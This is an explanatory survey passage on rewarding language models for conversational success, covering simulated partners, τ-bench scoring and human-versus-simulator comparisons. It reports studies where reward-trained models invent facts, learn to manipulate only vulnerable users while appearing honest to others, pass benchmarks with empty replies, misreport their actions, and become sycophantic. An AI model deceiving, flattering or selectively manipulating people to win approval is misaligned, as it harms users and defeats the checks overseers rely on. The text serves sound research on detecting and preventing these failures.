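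GPT-4o can score an utterance after seeing what followed, but a model in training has to choose its words before then. A separate reward model therefore learns to predict GPT-4o's score from the conversation so far. The model in training, a Qwen with 7 billion parameters, first imitates conversations by GPT-4o. It then trains with GRPO on single replies, which the reward model scores. Unlike in CollabLLM, no partner responds at this stage, so the training resembles RLHF with GPT-4o's hindsight scores in place of human preference labels.

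In the hardest scenarios, a model trained only by imitation reached a goal score of 6.76. Reinforcement learning with the same score for every utterance lowered this to 5.61, while scoring each utterance separately raised it to 7.21, and adding the relationship and knowledge dimensions raised it to 7.81. The trained model reached only 6.69 when GPT-4o had to score each utterance without reading the rest of the conversation.

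Yu and colleagues also tested for *reward hacking*, in which a model's score rises without a real improvement. They tried five models as the judge and five as the partner, and their method beat the imitation model every time. They conclude that the model learned real social skills, but human ratings only partly support this.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal rating | People's goal rating | Correlation |
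|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Utterance rewards for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Utterance rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

People rated the full method highest, and GPT-4o agreed with them more about which of that method's conversations had gone well. But adding the two extra dimensions raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09, so GPT-4o's overestimate grew from about 1.4 points to 1.9. Agreement among five language models can't rule out a shared preference that people don't have. The human ratings come from four internal annotators and 28 conversations per model, so the 0.09 may not be a real improvement.

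Some behaviour outside the reward got worse. Across all scenarios, the average score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the full method, but was −0.06 when only the goal was rewarded. Perhaps rewarding a character for closeness and new information also makes it confide more. The final model's utterances averaged 77 words, up from 37 after imitation. Yu and colleagues interpret the length as richer participation, but a person might find it tiring.

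The paper acknowledges that a misleading claim can help win a negotiation, and that existing tests may miss manipulation and deception. Its safety tests covered toxic text and moral questions, and the model did about as well as before or better on them. The tests didn't measure whether the model told its partners the truth.

### When a false statement earns more

The risk follows directly from the reward. Suppose that a true statement persuades the partner with probability $p_{\text{true}}$ and a false one with probability $p_{\text{false}}$. If persuasion earns 1, and a check catches the false statement with probability $d$ and deducts $\lambda$, the false statement earns more on average when

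$$p_{\text{false}} - p_{\text{true}} > d\lambda.$$

Without a check, $d$ is zero, so the reward favors the false statement if it has any advantage. If the true statement works 50% of the time and the false one 56%, a penalty of 1 removes the advantage only if the check catches more than 6% of falsehoods. If the model occasionally makes the false statement during training, the reward will reinforce it, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Earlier examples are the negotiators in *Deal or No Deal?* feigning interest and the crewmates in *Among Us* inventing evidence.

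The argument assumes that falsehoods persuade better, which won't always be true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the argument on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personas, who each read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

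The audience chose without seeing the source text, so it could recognise an invented claim only if the claim sounded implausible. The writer was, however, instructed to stay faithful to the source.

El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought of the messages. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the results with text feedback for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each task.

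| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model (%) | Content flagged | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| | | Populism | 26.69 | 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| | | Populism | 23.02 | 24.97 |
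| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98 | 1.37 |

All six models became more popular with the audience, and nine of the ten rates of flagged content rose. In one example, an article reports that a bombing killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote 80 in its post. In another, a pitch for a watch case calls it silicone, although the product description doesn't mention the material.

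The headline figures make the effect sound larger. El and Zou report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. Their summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The increase in sales misrepresentation may be noise. For the untrained Llama, three runs of the same check flagged between 1.76% and 2.54% of pitches, a wider range than the average increase after training.

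The checks are narrow. The one for "disinformation" flags only numbers or quantitative claims that aren't in the source, so it misses false statements without numbers and can flag true figures from elsewhere. Populist language may be unwelcome without being deceptive.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its posts became more popular, so higher engagement doesn't require more invented numbers. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and the gains in popularity were similar or larger. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The amount of deception the reward encourages evidently depends on the simulated audience.

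The flagged inventions can explain only a small part of the models' success. Qwen's rate of flagged posts rose by 3.1 percentage points. Even if inventions had raised each additional flagged post's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, they would account for only about 1.6 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. Most of the gain must come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration that the checks don't detect. If the gain comes mostly from style, developers could remove the inventions without losing much of the benefit.

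In a test with 38 participants and 49 products, people also preferred Llama's trained sales pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in simulation. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats all 925 choices as independent even though each person made many. Still, the agreement with simulation is closer than in most of the work on chat assistants. Simulation may transfer well here because the participants, like the simulated audience, compared two descriptions without handling either product, so they couldn't check what they read.

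### Approval from a few susceptible users

Developers of chat assistants increasingly consider training on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied this using reinforcement learning with simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways to win approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

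The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection. Suppose, for example, that all users approve of an honest reply 70% of the time, while 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the others approve of a manipulative one.

| Strategy | Average approval when 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.700 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.313 |
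| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.705 |

A model that treats all users alike earns the most reward by being honest. But a language model reads the conversation before it replies, and if the conversation contains signs of vulnerability, the targeted strategy earns the most. Its advantage over honesty averages only 0.005 across all conversations but is 0.25 in those with vulnerable users. A method like GRPO, which compares several replies to the same user, trains on that larger difference whenever the user is vulnerable.

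The same numbers make the behaviour hard to find, because average approval barely changes and a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. A test would have to include such users deliberately, so the developer would need to know in advance what makes someone vulnerable.

Williams and Carroll discuss two safeguards: continuing safety training alongside the reward, and using LLM judges to filter out problematic replies during training. Neither changes which replies users approve of. Safety training shows the model good behaviour in the situations it covers, but these may not include the signs that identify a vulnerable user. A filter removes only the replies that the judge recognises as problematic, so any manipulation it misses remains.

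### Ways to make honesty pay

The most direct remedy is to penalise false statements. Instructing the model to be truthful is weaker because it doesn't affect the reward, and it did not stop the increases that El and Zou measured. A moderate penalty also worked much better than an instruction for the maths tutors.

Penalising a model for inventing facts should be practical when there is a source to check against, as in all three of El and Zou's tasks. They suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training, but warn that no set of individual checks can cover every kind. A penalised model might still make claims that mislead without being clearly false, such as the statement by their version trained without text feedback that the watch case was "made from high-quality materials". In a negotiation, there may be no source to check against, since the speaker's true limits are private.

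Another remedy is a better-informed partner. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise inventions because they can draw on outside knowledge, though their own test gave human participants no way to do so. A simple experiment would be to show the simulated audience the product description, which would remove much of the reward for inventing a material if the audience compared the texts carefully. Training the partner to recognise falsehoods is harder because it requires known answers, as it did for the verifier in the prover–verifier games. The result with 2% vulnerable users also implies that informing most partners isn't enough when the speaker can recognise the rest.

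Training could also delay the reward until the partner has found out the truth. Suppose that an honest pitch sells to 50% of customers, of whom 5% return the product, and a false one sells to 56%, of whom 20% return it. If the reward is 1 when a customer buys and keeps the product and 0 otherwise, the honest pitch earns 0.475 on average and the false one 0.448. Yu and colleagues' method doesn't do this, because its hindsight covers only the conversation, which ends before either character learns whether the other kept a promise.

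Delaying the reward works only if the truth comes out and affects it. A buyer can feel what a watch case is made of, but a voter may never learn that a figure in a campaign statement was invented. In simulation, the developer also has to supply the facts that the partner will discover, because a simulated buyer that knows only what was in the sales pitch has no reason to return the product.

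## What a simulated success score says about communicative quality

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant to send a pending order to a new address and to say what the order cost. The assistant asks which order the customer means, reads back the new address, waits for a yes, makes the change and gives the total.

A second assistant gets the same request. It asks for the customer's postcode three times and puts the new address on the wrong order. It then notices the mistake, restores the old address and changes the right order. It gives the total but doesn't mention the mistake.

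Both conversations end with the same correct database, and both customers learn the total. A reward that checks only these two things is 1 for both, so GRPO would give them the same advantage. Training would then reinforce the repeated questions and the silence about the mistake as strongly as the clear exchange. The conversations differ in *communicative quality*, which is how well a speaker's words serve the person addressed. It includes clarity, honesty, effort and tone as well as task success.

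### How τ-bench scores a conversation

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used test of customer-service agents that relies on this kind of check. It has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and a set of tools, which are functions that read or change a database. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools. When the customer ends the conversation, a program computes the reward

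$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Each factor is 0 if its own condition is not met.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. The reward is 1 if the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions "54.04" and "41.64". Her instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief, but the agent earns nothing extra for responding kindly.

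The score depends partly on communication, since the agent has to find out what Davis wants and tell her the two amounts. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures by a GPT-4o agent and found that just over half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong or missing information for the customer. But they acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not mean the conversation was good. For example, an agent could break the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, and still get a reward of 1.

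An agent can even pass without communicating at all. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent did. Some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, so the program scores an empty response the same as a correct refusal.

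The simulated customer can also distort the score. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which describes the benchmark's successor, reports that simulated customers made errors in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. These errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations. *ARGUS* (2026) warns that simulators can also inflate success rates by revealing their constraints too early or inventing details.

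### People in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, all with the same GPT-5.2 agent, and compared the participants with 31 simulators.

They summarised the comparison in a *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

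$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})}{6}.$$

The four $D$ scores measure how closely the simulator's behaviour matches people's in style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to problems. ECE (expected calibration error) is the average difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. MAE (mean absolute error) is the average difference between the simulator's and people's ratings of the agent, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

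Each $D$ score averages several features of the customer's messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

People used polite words in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%, giving a score of 47.6. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, giving a score of 6.7.

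The table shows the results for three simulators. The first column compares groups of participants with one another, which gives a realistic upper limit.

| Component | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
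| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, but it was still far from matching people, especially in style. Simulators tended to write polite, complete sentences and give information before the agent needed it. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

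Simulators also rarely objected when something went wrong. Some people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators often apologised or suggested another approach. GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. With the same agent and tasks, most general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would overestimate the agent's success with these participants by 14 percentage points.

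UserLM scored low partly because it learned to continue ordinary chats, while τ-bench requires a customer to follow detailed instructions. UserLM sometimes even introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It could still be useful for training, since Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with a simulator of similar design.

The index is also fairly crude. It compares averages, so a simulator could match people's rate of polite words by adding "please" to random messages. The score for reactions to problems counts angry or accusatory words in every turn, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

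Making a model behave more like people in one way can make it less like them in others. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

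### When people and programs disagree

After each conversation, participants reported whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as its efficiency and how human it seemed, and GPT-5.1 rated the agent too. On a three-step scale for human-likeness (no, partially, yes), GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 steps higher than people's, or 55% of the scale. It overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale but was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete. GPT-4 also gave inflated ratings in *SOTOPIA-π*, although those were ratings of goal completion.

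The program's reward had little relation to people's judgments. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the program's check (a reward of 0) as fully successful, compared with 67% of those that passed (a reward of 1). Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were also nearly the same for both groups.

The people weren't necessarily right where they disagreed with the program. The survey had a separate answer for tasks the agent couldn't complete because of a policy it had clearly explained, and the reward was 1 in 81% of the conversations with that answer. If the 33% includes these refusals, part of the disagreement is only about whether a correct refusal counts as success.

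Participants also didn't know which single outcome the program would accept. They could approve a confident message about the wrong change, or depart from their instructions and reach a sensible result that the program marked as a failure. The program's check is better evidence about the database, but people can better judge whether the conversation was tiresome.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of newer agents, mainly to find out whether satisfaction predicts task success. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied the raters (57.5%), nearly the same as its failure rate across the whole sample (57.3%), so satisfaction did not predict success. Ratings of clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness did no better.

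These raters only read the transcripts, so they may have missed things a customer would notice. But Zhou and colleagues' participants judged conversations they had taken part in, and their judgments also had little relation to the program's scores.

An LLM judge did better when it could see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it rated. When Bodhwani and colleagues hid that information from a judge and asked only how the conversation felt, the judge's ratings were almost as uninformative as people's. The difference seems to come mainly from the evidence and instructions a judge receives.

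Even the better judge was less reliable for close comparisons. It ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as the program, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents had similar success rates, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. This matters for training because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts by one model, and these attempts are likely to be closer in quality than conversations by a strong agent and a weak one.

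### Whose success the score predicts

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied how much an agent's success rate depends on who the customer is. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. Across the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader could easily mistake this gap of nearly nine points for an improvement in the agent.

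They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. GPT-4o had played both roles in five test runs of every shop task, and the researchers chose three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. They measured the difference between simulated and human customers with another version of the calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|.$$

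Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

The agent completed 45.2% of tasks with participants in the United States. Its average with simulated customers was 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each level of simulated success. The calibration error was 15.1 points, but the averages were closer than that because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks that succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

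The result for the hardest tasks is partly a product of the method. A success rate of zero can't be an overestimate, and an agent that completes a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. The same reasoning doesn't explain the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks, because a rate of 60% could have been wrong in either direction.

The size of the error also depended on who the people were. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

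| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

The simulated customer was the worst substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. A lower success rate explains part of this pattern, since the simulated rates were the same for every group. But it can't explain all of it, because the calibration error was larger for Indian participants than for Kenyans, even though the agent completed more tasks with Indian participants.

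Among Americans aged 55 or over, the agent succeeded at 52.1% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Only 22 people were in the African American Vernacular English group. The researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so dialect may not be the only cause of the gap. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

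Adjusting the simulator for one group can make it worse for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use fewer polite words, the calibration error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The instruction also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so even a small change in the customer's manner can change which tasks look hard.

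The causes of failure differed as well. The researchers examined 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and they blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures. Blaming the customer could make the agent look better than it is, because a good question might have prevented the customer's mistake. Yao and colleagues argue that an agent should be able to handle customers with different skills and knowledge.

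Both studies with human customers have important limits. The participants were acting out instructions, usually for pay, and didn't lose a refund if the agent made a mistake. Both used τ-bench, whose task errors affect the success rates, though comparing people and simulators on the same tasks reduces that problem. In each study, people talked to only one agent, GPT-4o in one and GPT-5.2 in the other, and newer agents may cope better with terse or frustrated customers. Neither study trained an agent on the reward, so the results concern what the score measures rather than what a model would learn from it.

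Zhou and colleagues' human sample may also be more uniform than real customers. They used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it was more likely to reject unusual conversations, the true difference between people and simulators could be larger.

### Three questions, three measurements

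A simulated success score can seem to answer three questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Suitable measurement | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | A program that checks the outcome and the steps taken | Confusion, wasted effort and unmet needs |
| Did the conversation serve this person? | Ratings by people who took part | Errors they couldn't see |
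| Would someone else have understood? | Conversations with unfamiliar partners | Needs that none of those partners has |

A program is the best choice for the first question if it has a reliable record and a correct definition of success. It should check more than the final state. In the invented example, a log of every change would show that the second assistant had put the address on the wrong order. A rule requiring the customer's agreement before each change would also catch the breach of policy that Yao and colleagues describe.

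A correct outcome doesn't show that an assistant communicated well, because people want different kinds of help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) scores task success separately from whether an assistant met a simulated user's particular needs. In customer service, some users doubted themselves and wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records. For these users, task scores averaged 78.7 and needs scores averaged 37.1. The assistants usually dealt with the request but left the doubt unresolved. A developer wrote these needs, so real customers would have to confirm how much the unresolved doubt matters.

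Ratings should come from the people who took part, because they know how much effort the conversation required. But good ratings can be suspect if the agent controls what the user knows. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that some agents misreported what they had done. In one group of 205 cases, misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction. Training on such ratings could favour the second assistant's silence, so developers also need to check the agent's account against the record.

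The third question is whether the agent's communication works with more than one partner. The private codes and the cross-simulator tests of trained assistants showed that a high success rate with a familiar partner doesn't establish this. The speaker in the summarisation game also earned more reward without improving its grammar. A useful test keeps the task and the success check the same, uses partners the agent didn't train with, and reports the result for each group separately. For the Americans aged 55 or over in Seshadri and colleagues' study, a simple average of the two dialect groups would give a success rate of about 43% and hide a 19-point difference.

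Success with a new partner is still indirect evidence of understanding, because a customer can approve a change without knowing what it is. A more direct test would be to ask the customer, or someone reading the conversation for the first time, what the agent had done, and compare the answer with the log. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the agent had completed the task, but not what they thought it had changed.

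## How interaction rewards compare with instruction tuning and RLHF

Developers choosing between an interaction reward and instruction tuning or RLHF need a fair comparison, with the same starting model, data, amount of computation and test with people for each method. Otherwise, one method can look better because its model started out stronger, copied a stronger model's replies or trained for longer.

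Few studies keep all four the same. Playpen's SFT and GRPO runs used different games, and CollabLLM's assistant was first trained to imitate GPT-4o. Suh and colleagues came closer, but they didn't have people compare their simulator-trained assistants with the one trained on single replies. No study appears to have spent equal budgets on simulated conversations and on fresh preference labels for the same task, then had people compare the two models.

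Tests with people more often compare a trained model with its base model. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people got results closer to a reference with an assistant trained to clarify than with its base model. The trained assistant used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, even after adjusting for the number of questions. The reduction came from its internal reasoning, while the text that people saw grew by 131 tokens. This is good evidence for training an assistant to clarify, but the same effort put into RLHF might have helped as much.

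### What ordinary tuning does to conversation

Much of the case against ordinary tuning concerns *grounding*, the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds of grounding act in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. A clarification request checks what the other person meant, an acknowledgement such as "I see" signals understanding, and a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood.

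They took 100 emotional support conversations, 100 English lessons and 100 appeals for charity donations. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a language model was given the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then classified the grounding acts in the human and generated messages.

On average, GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people. In emotional support, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 10.8% of the model's, and the model never asked for clarification. In the English lessons, though, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% and 12.0% of messages).

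To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and repeated the emotional support test at ten points during each stage of training. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure whether the model used grounding acts at the same moments as people. Instruction tuning had no clear effect on agreement, which then fell as DPO training continued.

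Llama models trained on real human feedback showed the same pattern. After PPO, the frequency of grounding acts fell by 7.0% and agreement with people fell by 39.0%. After DPO, they fell by 12.1% and 42.5%.

The timing of Mistral's grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and acknowledgments, was a bigger problem than their frequency. The DPO model asked fewer follow-up questions than the instruction-tuned one, but it acknowledged what people said more often (in 19.1% of messages, up from 12.1%). Telling GPT-3.5 to use more grounding acts didn't fix the timing either. Its follow-up rate rose to 42.3%, well above the human rate, and its clarification requests coincided with people's slightly less often than expected by chance.

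The training data offers a partial explanation. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Optimising for these preferences would discourage questions, whether or not they were useful.

These results come from 2023 models, and some later models generate more questions. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) counted 276 questions from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 354 from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 383 from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. This count included questions whether or not they were relevant. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model requested clarification less than 0.1% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did request it, but only 42% of its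 questions were relevant to the task.

Neither set of figures separates the effect of preference training from the effects of model size or reasoning training, so it is unclear how much RLHF still suppresses grounding in the newest assistants. Counting questions is also a limited test, because grounding affects people's opinion of an assistant as well as the information it has. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that reaching a shared understanding doesn't make what follows correct. An assistant could ask a clarifying question, make the user feel understood and then give a wrong answer.

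### Preference labels that look ahead

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that models rarely ask clarifying questions because labellers see only the next reply. They kept RLHF's pairs of better and worse replies but based each label on the answer the user eventually received.

Suppose three people ask when the football season starts. Two mean American football and one means soccer. An immediate answer about American football satisfies two of the three. If the assistant asks which sport they mean and then answers all three correctly, the question ranks higher. In a tie, the immediate answer ranks higher, which discourages unnecessary questions.

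Simulated users provided the labels, but the expected answers came from datasets in which several people had answered the same question. For each expected answer, a trained model simulated a user's reply to the assistant's clarifying question, and a program checked whether the assistant's final answer matched the expected one.

The table gives F1 scores for 1,960 questions. F1 measures the overlap between an assistant's answers and the answers users expected. Every assistant in the table always asks a clarifying question.

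| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with labels from an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then DPO with labels from the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Both kinds of DPO used the same starting model and the same candidate questions, so this is a cleaner comparison than most. But the labels differed in source as well as timing, since those based on final answers used the dataset's known answers, while the reward model had learned general preferences from other conversations. Looking ahead also didn't guarantee a better result. When Zhang and colleagues ranked questions by how probable each made the expected answers, Llama 2 scored only 27.2. CollabLLM's ablation supports looking ahead more directly, because removing only the simulated future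 turns made its reward less effective.

The simulated users may also have been too helpful. With the final-answer labels, Llama 2's score on questions with only one correct answer rose from 31.0 to 38.3, although those questions needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking helps even when a question is clear. But each simulated user had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply could still narrow the possibilities in a way that a person who didn't know the answer could not.

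When the Llama 2 assistant could choose between answering and asking, its F1 score was 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than random choices (52.1%). It was better at identifying clear questions it could already answer correctly. The study did not test the assistant with people, so it supports the labels as a way to produce useful questions for simulated users, but gives little evidence that the assistant can identify when a person needs one.

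### Feedback from a simulated society

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a larger simulation and compared their method with instruction tuning and RLHF. They wanted a model to learn social norms the way humans do, from others' reactions, so they built societies of 100 language-model agents arranged on a grid. The agents discussed 9,662 controversial or risky questions from a dataset made for RLHF.

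For each question, one agent drafted an answer, and nearby agents rated it and explained what was wrong. The agent then revised its answer using their comments and its memory of what it had said before. Separate observer models rated how engaging and how socially acceptable the answers were. These exchanges produced about 169,000 training examples.

Training started from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and had three stages. The model learned to prefer highly rated answers, then to write feedback on an answer, and finally to turn a bad answer into feedback and a better answer. The first and last stages used the loss

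$$L = L_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \ne \text{best}} \max\{L_{\text{best}} - L_i + M(r_{\text{best}} - r_i),\, 0\}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary training loss on answer $i$, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability, and $r_i$ is the answer's rating. $M$ sets how far apart the losses should be per point of rating difference, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison.

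Suppose the best answer has a rating of 6 and a loss of 1.2, while another has a rating of 3 and a loss of 1.5. If $M$ is 0.2, the losses should be at least 0.6 apart. They are only 0.3 apart, so the second answer adds $0.3\lambda$ to the loss. That term disappears once the gap reaches 0.6. The required gap is smaller when the ratings are closer, so the method uses more information than a simple choice between two replies.

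Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed the alternatives on six tests of harmlessness, moral judgement and truthfulness, including human ratings of the answers. They also found that training on feedback and revisions made the model more resistant to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

This is weaker evidence for simulated interaction than it seems. The alternatives, which included further supervised training, DPO and an open-source version of RLHF, could all train on the data from the simulated society. The results therefore mainly compare ways of using that data, and don't establish that the society gave better feedback than human labellers would have.

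The training signal also came from other models' feedback rather than from success at a task. No agent had to act on an answer, so the feedback couldn't be based on whether the agent had understood it or whether the advice worked. In this respect, the method resembles RLHF with a panel of LLM judges, although the written feedback and revisions give the model more to learn from than a score does.

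### Approval before and after the consequences

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 showed what can go wrong when training relies on approval. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

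OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company didn't measure each change's contribution.

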